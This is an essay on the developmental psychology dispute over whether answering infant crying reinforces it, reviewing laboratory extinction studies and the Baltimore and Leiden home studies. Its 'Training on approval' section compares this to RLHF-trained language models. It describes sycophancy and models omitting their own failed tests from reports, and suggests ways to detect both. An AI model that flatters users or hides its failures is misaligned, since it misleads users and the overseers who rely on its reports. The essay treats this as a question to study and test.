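# When Learners Trained on Caregiver Responses Seek Attention Instead of Signalling Need

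## The crying dispute and the comparison with approval-trained models

A seven-month-old baby begins to fuss, and a parent picks the baby up. The visit may relieve a need, such as hunger or a wet nappy. It may also reward the fussing, so that the baby fusses sooner the next time the parent walks away. Either way, the baby learns a little about what tends to follow a fuss. A single visit can have all these effects, and nobody watching it could tell which will matter most a month later.

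Developmental psychologists have argued since the 1970s over how such visits affect an infant over time. LibreTexts' *Why are the theories of Bowlby, Gewirtz, and Ainsworth so very different?*, a chapter of an open textbook, reduces the dispute to whether a mother's prompt responses to crying make later crying more or less likely. A similar question now arises for language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, because developers train many of them on human approval. People's responses shape both the infant, whose cries bring a parent, and the model, whose answers bring high ratings. Either might end up reporting its state accurately or producing whatever draws the response.

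"Need" here means the state that a signal should indicate. An honest signal varies with that state, so the receiver can infer the need from it. An attention-seeking signal occurs because it draws a response, whether or not the need is present. "Attention-seeking" describes what keeps the behaviour going and does not imply scheming. Bowlby (1969), in *Attachment and loss*, thought that for most of the first year a child probably makes no planned attempt to bring about the conditions that would end its distress.

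### Crying as a learned behaviour

Learning theorists start from reinforcement, a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. Ainsworth's (1969) review of the rival theories, *Object Relations, Dependency, and Attachment*, gives the standard distinction between positive reinforcers, which strengthen a response by appearing after it, and negative reinforcers, which strengthen it by going away. Both kinds can operate when a parent picks up a fussing baby. Being held reinforces the baby's fussing, and the end of the fussing reinforces the parent's picking the baby up. Gewirtz and Peláez-Nogueras (1987), in *Social-Conditioning Theory Applied to Metaphors Like "Attachment"*, describe this loop, in which a mother's attention controls her infant's protests and the end of the protests controls her attention.

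On this account, contingency matters more than the amount of affection. A response is contingent if somebody gives it because a particular behaviour occurred, and soon after it. A parent who talks to the baby just as often, but never straight after a fuss, gives the same attention without the contingency, so the theory does not predict more fussing. If the reinforcement stops altogether, the learned behaviour should decline, which psychologists call extinction. Stopping the reinforcement may be hard in practice. Jacob Gewirtz, the leading learning theorist in the dispute, held that a family's reactions are often so closely tied to a child's behaviour that they keep it going without anyone noticing how.

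His favourite case was the mother who is about to leave the room. The infant protests, and she stops, retraces her steps, hesitates, reasons with the child or comes back for a hug. Gewirtz and Peláez-Nogueras argue that any of these kindly reactions could reinforce the protest, and that the mother's preparations for leaving could then become a cue for it. They add that behaviour some people see as loving mothering may produce the protests the mother is trying to soothe.

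Rajecki, Lamb and Obmascher (1978), in *Infantile attachment*, also quote Gewirtz's earlier argument that the cries that get reinforced will often be long or intense, because a cry that brings back an absent parent has usually had to carry across a distance or through a closed door. If so, loudness may be an unreliable measure of distress, since it may partly reflect which cries worked before.

Learning theorists separated expressive crying, which physical distress causes, from operant crying, which its consequences maintain, so their account does not advise parents to ignore a hungry baby. Hubbard and van IJzendoorn, two Leiden University researchers, write in *Responsiveness to infant crying* that before 1972 the child-care literature told parents to relieve physical distress but warned that prompt answers to every kind of cry could "spoil" the child, making it demanding and dependent.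 The distinction is hard to apply because a parent in the next room has to guess from the sound which kind of crying it is.

### Crying as a call for protection

John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, and Mary Ainsworth, the psychologist who developed and tested it, explained attachment in terms of evolution. Ainsworth defined attachment as an affectional tie that one person forms to another specific individual and that lasts through separations. Infants express it by crying, clinging, following and smiling, which bring the caregiver close or keep them there. Human newborns cling poorly compared with other young primates, so they depend heavily on signals. On this view, evolution preserved crying because it brought protection.

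The argument starts from the idea that a behaviour with a goal can stop when it reaches that goal. Hubbard and Van IJzendoorn argue in *Does Maternal Responsiveness Increase Infant Crying?* that if crying serves to keep a protective adult near, the adult's arrival should be enough to end it. In this model, the arrival ends the crying without rewarding it, roughly as a thermostat switches the heating off once the room is warm.

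The prediction about later crying also depends on what the infant comes to expect. Ainsworth (1979), in *Infant–Mother Attachment*, proposed that responsive care lets an infant gradually build a "working model" of the mother as generally accessible and responsive. An infant with that expectation has less reason to cry over mild discomfort, since help will come quickly if things get worse. LibreTexts adds that security should encourage ways of communicating distress other than crying. Bowlby similarly wrote that, for older children, more acceptance of attachment behaviour "may greatly reduce the intensity of such behaviour".

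Bowlby (1956) described the theory of spoiling, in which a child given too much early attention never learns to manage without it, and said he believed there was no evidence for it. His counter-evidence was the experience of child guidance clinics, which is a narrow base because clinics see children whom somebody has already found troubling.

The two camps made opposite predictions. Learning theorists expected contingent attention to increase crying, at least the operant kind, and attachment theorists expected prompt answers to reduce it. Their theories are closer than the dispute suggests. Bowlby's own account of how attachments form included feedback, by which some results strengthen a sequence of behaviour and others weaken it. Much later, Bosmans, Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues, a group that included prominent attachment researchers, published *A learning theory of attachment*. Both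 camps can accept that infants learn from what caregivers do. They disagree about whether an answered cry teaches the act of crying or an expectation about the caregiver that makes much crying unnecessary. It could teach both, in proportions that vary with the baby's age and the kind of cry.

The two sides also disagreed about method, and the dispute became public after Ainsworth and her colleague Silvia Bell published a home-observation study of Baltimore families in 1972. Learning theorists wanted studies that track particular responses and their immediate consequences, while attachment theorists wanted to watch families at home over months. Ainsworth's deeper complaint was that the operant approach almost ignored the infant's state. She had a point, at least about signals. A theory based only on behaviour and consequences can explain why a cry becomes frequent, but researchers also need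 some measure of hunger, pain or fear to tell whether a cry signals real need.

### The Strange Situation and the meaning of silence

Ainsworth is best known for the Strange Situation, a laboratory procedure for studying how infants signal and recover, as well as whether they cry. It lasts about twenty minutes. A caregiver brings a child of about one year into an unfamiliar room with toys. A stranger enters, the caregiver leaves and returns twice, and observers pay most attention to the reunions. The original work identified three patterns of behavior.

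In the secure pattern, the infant uses the caregiver as a base for exploring, tends to become distressed at separation, and goes to the caregiver at reunion. According to *Filming disorganized attachment* (Duschinsky and Reijman, 2016), the infant then accepts comfort and returns to play within three minutes. "Secure signalling" here means showing distress openly when in need and settling quickly once help arrives.

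In the avoidant pattern, the infant rarely cries when the caregiver leaves and looks or turns away when the caregiver returns. The usual explanation is that the caregiver has tended to rebuff the infant's distress. According to Granqvist, Sroufe and colleagues (2017) in *Disorganized attachment in infancy*, the infant shifts attention to the surroundings and communicates less feeling, which keeps the infant near a caregiver who dislikes close contact. An infant who seems calm may therefore still be distressed.

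In the resistant pattern, also called ambivalent, the infant may be upset even before the separation, and at reunion both seeks contact and angrily resists it. The theory links this pattern to a caregiver who has responded unreliably, because intense distress holds the attention of someone who might otherwise not respond. Researchers later added a disorganised category for infants whose conflicted, disoriented or fearful behaviour does not fit any of the three patterns.

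These labels describe a child's relationship with a particular caregiver rather than the child. The same infant can be avoidant with one parent and secure with the other, which suggests that infants adapt their signalling to each caregiver.

Learning theorists and attachment theorists also nearly agree about the resistant pattern. Ainsworth's 1969 review reports that learning theorists suggested mildly rejecting parents, who usually reward dependent behaviour but sometimes ignore or punish it, would strengthen that behaviour, because intermittent reinforcement makes habits persistent. An attachment theorist would describe the child of such parents as unsure of the caregiver, but both would expect the child to cry a lot.

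The avoidant pattern makes it hard to settle the dispute by counting cries. A quiet baby may be content, may have stopped crying because crying brought no response, or may be hiding distress from a caregiver who rejects it. Counting cries would score all three as equally successful. To tell them apart, an observer needs evidence of the need that is independent of the signal, and the same is true when the learner is a machine.

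### Training on approval

A language model first learns to predict how passages continue from a very large body of text. This makes it fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but does not make it consistently answer questions helpfully. Many developers therefore add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two or more answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The developers use many of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. They then adjust the language model over many rounds to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Most of those outputs are scored without a person ever reading them.

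People may prefer one answer to another because it is correct, is easier to follow, sounds more confident, or agrees with what they already thought. Training on preferences can strengthen any of these features, and if people choose agreement more often than correction, the model may learn to agree. Approval-seeking means choosing outputs for the approval they bring rather than for their accuracy. Sycophancy is approval-seeking towards a user, such as endorsing a false belief or praising a weak essay. Honest reporting means giving what the model's evidence supports, including its doubts, errors and failures. As with the crying infant, these terms describe patterns of output and do not require that a model wants to be liked.

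The parts of the two situations line up as follows.

| Role | Infant | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | The infant | The model during training |
| Caregiver | A parent or other regular carer | The people who judge outputs, and the reward model that stands in for them |
| Signal | Crying, fussing, reaching | An answer, or a report on the model's own work |
| Need | Hunger, pain, fear | The truth about the user's question, or the model's own doubts and failures |
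| Response | Coming, feeding, holding, talking | A higher or lower score, which changes later outputs |

The fourth row is the awkward one, because two different things can fill the place of "need" for a model.

One state that a model's answer ought to report is the truth about what the user asked. Suppose a user wrongly claims that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol. Whether it is safe is a fact outside the model, and a careful rater can look it up. An answer that follows the user's belief instead of the fact is sycophantic.

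A model can also signal the condition of its own work. Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program, and two of the automatic tests still fail afterward. An honest report would mention the two failures. This is closer to the infant's case, since the signal is about the signaller and the receiver may have no other easy way to learn of the problem. A rater who sees only a cheerful summary cannot mark it down for omitting the failures.

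Sycophancy and hidden failures need separate measurements, because evidence of sycophancy is weak evidence about hidden failures. A model could firmly correct users' false beliefs and still not mention its own failed tests, or it could admit every failure and still flatter users.

The comparison supplies hypotheses to test on models, but the history of the crying dispute cannot confirm them, and a model has neither hunger nor an evolved tie to its raters. Gewirtz's side of the argument suggests that if raters reward agreement whether or not the user is right, agreement will become more common and less informative to the user. An experimenter can test this by asking the same question with a true and then a false belief attached, and checking whether the answer changes. The avoidant pattern suggests that if raters mark down admissions of failure, the admissions may become rarer while the failures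 do not. Detecting this requires a record of failures that does not depend on the model's own reports. Secure signalling suggests, more hopefully, that a model will keep reporting trouble if accurate reports reliably earn a good response, even when the news is unwelcome.

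## How caregiver attention can reinforce crying

In Gewirtz's example of the departing mother, she reaches for her bag, which is the cue, and the baby whimpers. She turns back and says something soothing. The next time she reaches for the bag, the baby is a little more likely to whimper. Tiredness or surprise can produce the first whimper without any training. The account concerns how the rate of whimpering changes afterwards.

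Psychologists call the result a discriminated operant, meaning a behaviour the learner produces mainly when a cue signals that the consequence is available. A baby who had learned that fussing brings attention when the bag comes out should fuss mostly then, and mostly with the person who turns back, whereas one who had learned only that fussing brings attention might fuss at any hour. Gewirtz and Peláez-Nogueras therefore reject the idea that such behaviour is a trait the child carries from one situation to another.

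In the second half of the loop, the end of the crying rewards the parent. Crying is shrill and its cause is often unclear, so a parent tries one thing after another until it stops, then credits whatever came last. The relief is immediate, but any increase in fussing shows only over days or weeks, so the parent is unlikely to connect it to what brought the relief.

Some of the evidence for the parent's half of this loop comes from an experiment described in an abstract reproduced in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*. Eleven undergraduates looked after a baby doll while a recording of an infant's cry played. A particular act of care, such as rocking, stopped the cry or kept it from starting, and this arrangement controlled what nine of the 11 did. Nine participants also went through a phase in which nothing they did could stop the cry. Two of them persisted for a while with the act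 that used to work, then gave it up once a different form of care began to end the crying. A recording is a poor substitute for one's own child, but the experiment shows that the end of a cry can shape an adult's caregiving even without affection.

The same relief can reinforce harmful responses if they happen to stop the crying. Witts et al. (2023), who were interested in the processes behind abusive head injuries, called for studies that give equal attention to the infant's and the caregiver's behaviour under natural conditions. They acknowledged that such studies would be slow and expensive.

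### The departure experiment

Gewirtz and Peláez-Nogueras ran the most direct test of whether caregiver attention reinforces infants' crying. They brought 18 middle-class mothers and their babies, aged 6 to 11 months, into a laboratory for sessions of about 25 minutes, usually three times a week. The baby sat in a playpen with a few simple toys at the far end of a long room. An experimenter watched on a monitor next door and told the mother through an earphone what to do and when.

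Each trial began with an exaggerated departure lasting about twenty seconds. The mother stood up, waved, said goodbye and walked slowly towards the door. She stopped to take her purse and said goodbye again. At the open door she turned, told the baby to be good, said goodbye a third time and went out. The experimenters scored protests during the departure separately from protests while she was outside.

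In the contingent condition, the mother responded to every protest immediately. She turned to the baby and said, "What's the matter baby, Mommy will be right back", coming back in first if she was already outside. In the noncontingent condition, she said much the same things about as often, but never within six seconds of a protest. Ten babies had the contingent condition first, then the noncontingent one. Eight had the reverse order, and seven of those then returned to the noncontingent condition.

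While the mother was leaving, 17 of the 18 infants protested more when responses were contingent on protests than when they were not. All 18 did so once she was out of the room. In the eight infants who started in the noncontingent condition, the share of trials with a protest rose by at least 60 percentage points when protests began to bring a response. In the seven who returned to the noncontingent condition, it fell by at least 60 points. The order of the conditions made no reliable difference, so the passing weeks or growing familiarity with the room cannot easily explain the result.

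The equal amounts of attention matter because a mother's voice can affect a baby in ways other than by rewarding protests. It may excite or soothe the baby, or draw attention to the fact that she is leaving. If the mothers had talked more in the contingent condition, any of these effects could have produced the extra protests, even without reinforcement. Since the amount and content of the attention were roughly matched, the main remaining difference between the conditions is when the attention came.

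Despite the match, the noncontingent condition was not neutral. The mother had to wait at least six seconds after a protest, so her attention tended to arrive while the baby was doing something else, such as playing quietly. The schedule's technical name, differential reinforcement of other behaviour, is more accurate than "noncontingent". While the mother was outside, the experimenters also gradually lengthened the delay, up to three minutes, to train the baby to tolerate her absence. Rewarding calm may therefore have reduced protests as much as withholding attention from them did. A further condition, with attention at random moments, would have helped to separate the two effects.

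Gewirtz and Peláez-Nogueras said openly that they had designed the study to make the difference between treatments as large as possible. They kept each baby in a condition until its behaviour met a criterion, then compared the final sessions. For the period outside, the criterion was a protest on every trial of a session when protests brought attention, and on no more than one trial in six when they did not. This is a reasonable way to test whether a contingency can control a behaviour, but the size of the effect is weak evidence of what a few days of ordinary parenting would do. The score was the share of trials that contained a protest, so a single whimper counted the same as a long wail.

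*Contingent Maternal Attention as Determinant of Infant's Protest Responses* (Sanchez, 1997), a master's thesis that Gewirtz supervised, found the same effect with a stricter test of the cue. Ten infants aged six to nine months sat in a high chair with their mothers behind them while the room alternated unpredictably between light and darkness, twelve seconds at a time. In one phase, a protest in the dark was followed by about three seconds of touching, talking or a toy, while in the light only behaviour other than protest was. Another phase reversed the rule. All ten infants came to protest more in the lighting where protest brought attention. Tiredness or a bad mood is unlikely to explain this result, since either should have led to protests in both light and dark.

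The timing of attention may not have been the only influence on protests in the thesis. When attention followed protests, infants reached the criterion in fewer trials in the dark than in the light, and their protests took longer to fade in the dark. Sanchez suggests that the infants' bedtime protests may have been rewarded before the study, or that sudden darkness during waking hours makes babies uneasy. If the second explanation is right, an infant's state affects how readily attention reinforces protests.

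### When adults stop answering

In the departure studies, researchers first increased protests and then reduced them. Earlier researchers started with children who already cried a lot, and tested whether they would cry less if adults stopped responding to the crying.

Etzel and Gewirtz (1967) studied two infants, aged 6 and 20 weeks. According to Hubbard and van IJzendoorn, an experimenter stopped responding to the crying and instead rewarded behaviour incompatible with it, such as eye contact and smiling, and the crying fell steadily. Etzel and Gewirtz concluded that operant crying can emerge within the first four months of life. Because the study had only two infants and both changes were made together, it is unclear how much of the decline came from ignoring the cries and how much from giving the infants a better way to get a response.

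*The elimination of tantrum behavior by extinction procedures* (Williams, 1959) describes the case that made extinction famous, a boy of 21 months who screamed at bedtime unless an adult stayed with him until he slept. His parents began putting him to bed, closing the door and not going back. He screamed for 45 minutes the first time, but by the tenth bedtime he no longer cried when they left. About a week later he screamed after an aunt put him to bed, and she returned and stayed until he fell asleep. The tantrums came back, and the family had to repeat the procedure. The relapse makes it less likely that he had simply outgrown the tantrums over the first ten bedtimes.

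Hart, Allen and colleagues reported in 1964 that preschool teachers got similar results with two boys, Alan and Bill, who often cried over small mishaps. The teachers used their attention to encourage more effective reactions to mild pain and frustration. Hart and colleagues were more careful than most to separate operant crying from expressive crying, which they called respondent. They thought that almost any teacher or parent could tell the two apart by intuition, but that judging reasonably exactly required watching the particular child closely every day. By the age of three, children differ too much in how they react to pain for a general rule to work.

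Alan and Bill could also talk, and their teachers, who could see them fall over, had more evidence of why they were crying than the parent of a six-week-old has.

A larger trial, *Reducing bedtime tantrums* (1989), randomly assigned 36 toddlers and preschool children to graduated extinction, "positive routines" or a control group. Parents in the graduated extinction group put the child to bed and ignored the tantrums. Parents using positive routines moved bedtime to the hour when the child naturally fell asleep, led the child through several enjoyable activities beforehand, and then gradually made bedtime earlier. Positive routines make sense only if some children protest because they are not yet sleepy, a cause parents would miss if they attributed every bedtime tantrum to past attention.

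Larson and Ayllon (1990), in *The Effects of Contingent Music and Differential Reinforcement on Infantile Colic*, used the approach in the homes of eight babies with colic, a diagnosis for otherwise healthy infants who cry excessively for no apparent reason. The babies were three to seven weeks old and cried in roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the observed intervals. When a baby had been quiet and alert for thirty seconds, the parents turned on music and gave affectionate attention. When the baby cried, they turned the music off and first fed, burped or changed the baby as needed. If the crying continued, they put the baby in a carrier away from them for three to five minutes.

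Crying fell by about three quarters or more in all eight babies. It resumed when the parents went back to their usual routine and fell again when they restarted the treatment, so the natural fading of colic cannot explain the pattern. Music that played regardless of what the baby was doing made no appreciable difference. But the treatment combined music, attention for being calm, and separation for crying, and Larson and Ayllon did not test attention alone. By telling parents to check for physical needs before each separation, they also tacitly acknowledged that the crying might have had causes other than its consequences.

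### Why ignored crying can persist or briefly get worse

Most parents respond to some cries and not others. Intermittent reinforcement, in which a behaviour is rewarded only some of the time, usually makes the behaviour more persistent once the rewards stop. Suppose one baby's cries always bring a parent and another baby's bring one about a quarter of the time. If both parents stop coming, the first baby's next cry goes unanswered for the first time. The second baby has often had three cries in a row go unanswered before a fourth brought a parent.

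Caregiver attention can also affect how long a baby cries. A parent who tries to ignore the crying but gives in after twenty minutes has rewarded a twenty-minute cry. If this happens often, the baby may learn to keep crying, and the parent may conclude that ignoring does not work.

Larson and Ayllon used this reasoning against a study by Taubman (1984), which had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about colic. Taubman told one group of parents to leave a crying baby in the crib for up to half an hour before trying to calm it. The other group tried never to let the baby cry, and offered food, sucking, holding, stimulation or sleep. Crying dropped within a week in the second group but did not drop in the first. Larson and Ayllon replied that the crying persisted, as expected, because picking a baby up after half an hour of crying rewards persistence and so is not extinction.

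The reply works for the first group but is weaker for the second, whose parents were answering cries as fast as they could. On a simple conditioning account, that should have increased the crying. Larson and Ayllon suggested that these parents may have been meeting physical needs, though they found this hard to reconcile with the usual description of colicky babies as healthy and well fed. They also pointed out that Taubman relied on parents' reports of how long their babies cried rather than direct observation. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain the result. The theory could become impossible to disprove if researchers invoke intermittent reinforcement whenever ignoring cries fails and unmet need whenever responding succeeds. To avoid this, they would have to state before the study which cries they take to be operant.

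Even when adults stop responding completely, crying may rise before it falls. Psychologists call this an extinction burst, a temporary increase in the frequency, length or force of a behaviour soon after its reinforcement ends. This is hard for parents because the crying is worst just when they have started to ignore it. If they give in during the burst, they reward a louder or longer cry than the one they were trying to stop.

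Extinction bursts are not inevitable, though advice on ignoring tantrums often treats them as if they were. Lerman and Iwata (1995), in *Prevalence of the Extinction Burst and Its Attenuation During Treatment*, examined 113 sets of data on extinction and found a burst in 24 per cent. Bursts appeared less likely when therapists combined extinction with other procedures than when they used it alone, which favours teaching a child another way to get a response. The data came from behavioural treatment rather than ordinary infant care, so the figure for babies could be higher or lower.

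A count of episodes could also miss some bursts because it doesn't measure severity. If a child goes from five mild tantrums a day to four violent ones, the usual graph shows an improvement. LaVigna and Willis (2005) noted that researchers had not systematically studied the severity of individual episodes as an outcome. The 45 minutes that Williams's boy screamed on the first night may have been a burst, but an adult had always stayed with him before then, so there was no earlier night of unanswered screaming to compare it with.

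### How far the results reach

The experiments establish that attention can control a baby's protests, and the reversals make this hard to doubt. But the experiments are much weaker evidence about what causes most crying. An experimenter could probably train a child to cough for attention, even though most coughs come from colds.

Schaffer and Emerson (1964) used babies' protests at separation to trace the growth of attachment over the first 18 months, in a chart that has been widely reproduced. Gewirtz and Peláez-Nogueras argued that if mothers train protests without meaning to, the chart may partly reflect how mothers reacted. This is a good reason not to treat protest as a pure measure of attachment, but it does not show that training produced the rise in protest that Schaffer and Emerson found between 6 and 11 months. Protest could also have risen because babies were getting better at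 noticing that someone had gone. The laboratory evidence that protests can be trained throughout this period fits both explanations.

The samples were also skewed, because the infants who reacted most strongly to separation were the least likely to end up in the results. Gewirtz and Peláez-Nogueras accepted only infants whose mothers said they could stay in a playpen for at least 15 minutes. In the pilot work, most of the babies who had never been in a playpen cried intensely when placed in one, whatever toys it held. Sanchez lost six pairs besides the ten she reported, two of them because the infants could not bear having their mothers out of sight, even with the lights on. For infants like these, attention might have mattered less as a reward and more as relief than it did for the others.

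The protests were mild by design. In the departure experiment, the experimenter used a thirty-second pause before each trial to check that the baby was in good form. Sanchez had mothers feed and change their babies first, and she ended a session if a baby cried continuously for more than 15 seconds. These precautions kept hunger and serious distress from confounding the comparison, but they also restrict the findings to babies with no urgent need. Nobody tested whether the same contingency would control the crying of a hungry baby or one with an earache.

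The experimenters also had no independent measure of what the babies felt. Sanchez's observers looked for fearful faces and reported none, which is evidence against intense fear, but this check would have missed ordinary unease. Babies in the contingent condition may have learned to whimper without minding the departure any more than before, or the repeated returns may have made each departure more upsetting. Protest rates would look the same in both cases. Attention could also work as a reward only because the babies valued it, which an attachment theorist would take as a sign that they needed their mother nearby.

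Fifteen of the 18 mothers said without prompting that they were astounded at how quickly the protests declined in the noncontingent condition. Nearly all of those mothers described hesitating to leave the baby's side at home, for fear of a long and intense protest. Their hesitation could reflect mutual conditioning or ordinary reluctance to upset a baby. The experiment could not show which, because the mothers were following instructions throughout.

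Gewirtz and Peláez-Nogueras conceded that mothers do not normally respond to every protest, or so regularly, and that home observation would eventually have to confirm the mechanism. Until then, they relied on informal observation and the plausibility of the argument. Hubbard and van IJzendoorn cite some home data consistent with that argument. In a 1968 study of 54 first-born infants by Moss and Robson, babies whose mothers responded more quickly to fussing at one month fussed more often at three months.

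This kind of correlation is hard to interpret because mothers and babies condition each other. Quick responses may have increased the fussing, or babies who were already fussy may have trained their mothers to come quickly and then stayed fussy. Gewirtz and Boyd made a similar objection in 1977 to the Baltimore study, which had reported the opposite pattern. To separate the two influences, researchers need to observe the same families repeatedly and account for how much each baby cried at the start.

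## Whether prompt response lowers later crying

The dispute over crying is mainly about how months of ordinary care at home affect a baby, which laboratory experiments could not settle. Bell and Ainsworth (1972) followed families closely and concluded in *Infant Crying and Maternal Responsiveness* that babies whose mothers answered cries consistently and promptly came to cry less.

"Less crying" can mean fewer bouts or shorter ones. A baby who whimpers ten times an hour for twenty seconds each time cries more often than one who wails twice for five minutes each, but a third as long in total. Neither frequency nor duration shows whether a baby is securely attached, since an avoidant baby may also be quiet. Researchers have reached different conclusions about frequency, duration and security.

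### The Baltimore study

Observers visited 26 white, middle-class families for about four hours every three weeks throughout each baby's first year. They took notes during each visit and wrote them up afterwards as a narrative. Bell and Ainsworth used these narratives to work out how often each baby cried per waking hour in each quarter of the year, and for how many minutes. They also counted the crying episodes the mother ignored and the minutes the baby cried before she responded.

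In Bell and Ainsworth's study, the median baby cried for 7.7 minutes an hour in the first quarter of the first year and 4.4 in the last. Mothers who left more crying unanswered in one quarter tended to have babies who cried more in the next. During the first half-year, the mothers' habits were much steadier than the babies' crying. Bell and Ainsworth took this as evidence that differences between babies at the end of the year came from how their mothers had responded rather than from how irritable the babies were at birth. In the second half-year, heavy crying also predicted less responsive mothers. Bell and Ainsworth warned that ignored babies may cry more, which leads their mothers to respond even less.

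Close physical contact was the mothers' most common response and the best at stopping a cry. Over the year, though, the speed of the response seemed to matter more than its type.

According to Hubbard and van IJzendoorn, the Dutch parenting magazine *Ouders van Nu* reported the finding in September 1973 and based its later articles on crying solely on the Baltimore study. When another magazine repeated the older advice about spoiling in 1977, *Ouders van Nu* called that advice unscientific. The message had become a simple rule that responding promptly to crying cannot spoil a baby.

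### The exchange of 1977

Gewirtz and Boyd published their critique that same year. Their most damaging objection was that the measure of a mother's unresponsiveness depended on how much her baby cried. If one baby cries for ten minutes an hour and another for four, and both mothers leave half of the crying unanswered, the first mother scores five minutes of unresponsiveness and the second scores two, although they behave in the same way.

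Gewirtz and Boyd also argued that Bell and Ainsworth should have controlled for how much each baby had cried in the earlier quarter and how the mother was responding in the later one. Without those controls, a baby who kept crying a lot would look like a baby whose mother had made it cry. They added that testing overlapping measures separately raised the chance of a false positive, and that the observers' timing was too imprecise to rule out conditioning.

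The critics also objected that Bell and Ainsworth had measured unresponsiveness but drawn conclusions about responsiveness, as if each were the reverse of the other. In their reply, Bell and Ainsworth ran the analysis the critics had asked for, correlating the number of episodes a mother responded to with how often the baby cried in later quarters, and found no significant relationship. This result contradicted both their own conclusion about frequency and the learning theorists' expectation that answered cries would become more common.

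On the other points, Hubbard and Van IJzendoorn report that Ainsworth and Bell agreed that the overlap inflated the correlations within a quarter, but thought their sample was too small for the statistical controls. They had come to put more weight on duration than on frequency, because only duration had distinguished securely attached pairs from anxiously attached ones. They thought the whole critique amounted to a verdict of "not proven", and that the only satisfactory answer was "replication of findings with another sample".

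Several groups had run similar but not identical tests by the mid-1980s. Belsky and colleagues observed 60 mother-baby pairs and found less later crying in pairs that interacted more, but their measure of interaction left out responses to crying. Crockenberg and Smith found that mothers with more responsive attitudes had babies who fussed less at three months, but the mothers' observed behaviour did not predict crying. Grossmann and colleagues linked responsiveness to less crying at ten months, but they observed both at the same age, so either could have caused the other.

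### The Leiden replication

Frans Hubbard and Marinus van IJzendoorn carried out the closest replication, *Maternal Unresponsiveness and Infant Crying Across the First 9 Months* (1991), with 50 Dutch families in and around Leiden and The Hague. Each family had 12 home visits, three weeks apart, and was observed for nearly 22 hours in total. A wireless microphone stayed in the room with the baby and picked up crying that neither the mother nor the observer could hear. The observer logged the mother's actions on a portable computer synchronised with the tape. A cry counted as an episode if it lasted at least five seconds, and episodes had to be at least four seconds apart.

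The observers, unlike the mothers, knew the hypothesis and expected to confirm the Baltimore result, so any bias on their part should have favoured it.

The overall pattern was very close to the Baltimore results. Average crying fell from 6.5 minutes an hour in the first quarter to 3.2 in the third. The number of bouts barely changed, but each lasted about half as long on average. Mothers ignored a little over 40 per cent of episodes throughout, with wide differences between families.

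The main correlation also reappeared. Minutes of unanswered crying in the first quarter correlated .53 with minutes of crying in the second. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) Taken alone, this looks like good support for Bell and Ainsworth.

Two other correlations change the interpretation. Unanswered minutes correlated .81 with total crying in the same quarter, largely because unanswered crying is part of total crying. Crying in the first quarter correlated .64 with crying in the second, because babies who cried a lot tended to go on doing so. Now suppose that a mother's delays have no lasting effect whatever. Unanswered crying will still predict later crying, simply because it indicates how much the baby is crying already. The expected correlation is the product of the two figures:

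.81 × .64 ≈ .52

The persistence of crying is therefore enough to produce almost all of the observed correlation of .53. The Leiden papers do not include this multiplication, but their adjusted figure agrees with it. When Hubbard and Van IJzendoorn controlled for first-quarter crying, the correlation between early unresponsiveness and later crying dropped from .53 to .03. They also found that early crying predicted later unresponsiveness about as well as early unresponsiveness predicted later crying, so the correlations do not show which came first.

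This result removes the evidence that prompt responses reduce later crying, but it doesn't rule out a benefit. With 50 families, the 95% confidence interval around .03 runs from about −.25 to .31, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. Controlling for first-quarter crying may also remove part of a real effect. If quick responses in the first few weeks had already reduced a baby's crying by the third month, and the baby then stayed calmer, the analysis would attribute the later calm to the earlier calm and not to the quick responses.

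Hubbard and Van IJzendoorn suspected that reanalyzing the Baltimore data would lead to the same conclusion. That seems likely for the later quarters but less certain for the first half-year. Crying in that period was much less stable in Baltimore than in Leiden, so persistence would explain less of the correlation.

### Ignored more, cried less often

The Leiden results for frequency were easier to interpret, because the share of episodes a mother ignored did not depend on how many there were. A mother who ignores four cries out of ten scores 40 per cent, and so does one who ignores eight out of twenty. Contrary to Bell and Ainsworth's findings, the more episodes a mother ignored in the first quarter, the less often her baby cried in the second. This relationship held under the controls that Gewirtz and Boyd had called for, with a partial correlation of −.34. No similar relationship appeared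 in the third quarter.

Hubbard and van IJzendoorn reported a matching result for duration, using a new measure of how much each baby's crying changed from one quarter to the next. Babies whose mothers were less responsive in the first quarter reduced their crying more, with a standardised coefficient of −.48. That figure may be misleading, because the method could produce a negative coefficient even if early delays had no effect. The analysis held constant the minutes of unanswered crying in the second quarter, and a slow mother can have the same number of unanswered minutes as a quick one only if her baby cries less. A version based on the percentage of crying ignored, which largely avoids this problem, gave a weaker but still significant coefficient of −.28.

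Even the frequency result could have arisen without the mothers' responses affecting later crying. The researchers did not grade cries by intensity, and mothers presumably ignore feeble complaints more readily than screams. Babies who mostly complained feebly in the first three months may have been easier babies, who would have cried less often later whatever their mothers did.

Van IJzendoorn and Hubbard (2000) then observed the families in the Strange Situation when the infants were 15 months old (*Are infant crying and maternal responsiveness during the first year related to...*). They found that crying at home did not distinguish secure from insecure infants and was unrelated to how much they cried during the procedure. The mothers of avoidant infants had responded most promptly to crying.

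This finding fits poorly with the idea that infants become avoidant because caregivers rebuff their distress. A sample of 50 contains few avoidant infants, so the finding could be a fluke. But a fast response can also be a poor one. *Maternal unresponsiveness and infant crying* (Hubbard and van IJzendoorn, 1987) reviews a study by Belsky and colleagues, which found that mothers of avoidant infants tended to overstimulate them, while mothers of secure infants fell in the middle of the range. A mother who jiggles her baby, talks and offers toys at the first whimper would score very well for promptness, even if the baby didn't want that stimulation.

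### Differential responsiveness

The Leiden researchers explained their results by proposing differential responsiveness, in which a caregiver answers severe distress promptly but waits before answering mild fussing. On this hypothesis, cries of pain or hunger are part of an evolved attachment system, and a prompt response ends them without encouraging more. Fussing may instead follow ordinary conditioning. A short wait also gives the baby a chance to learn from dealing with a small problem, such as an awkward position.

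Differential responsiveness was closer to Bowlby's view than the Baltimore rule had been. Bowlby thought a mother acts instantly on a sudden cry of pain and "in her own time" on one that builds gradually. When Peter Wolff played recorded cries to mothers from the next room, almost all of them hurried to a pain cry, but their reactions to a hunger cry varied. Many parents may therefore respond this way without having heard of the idea.

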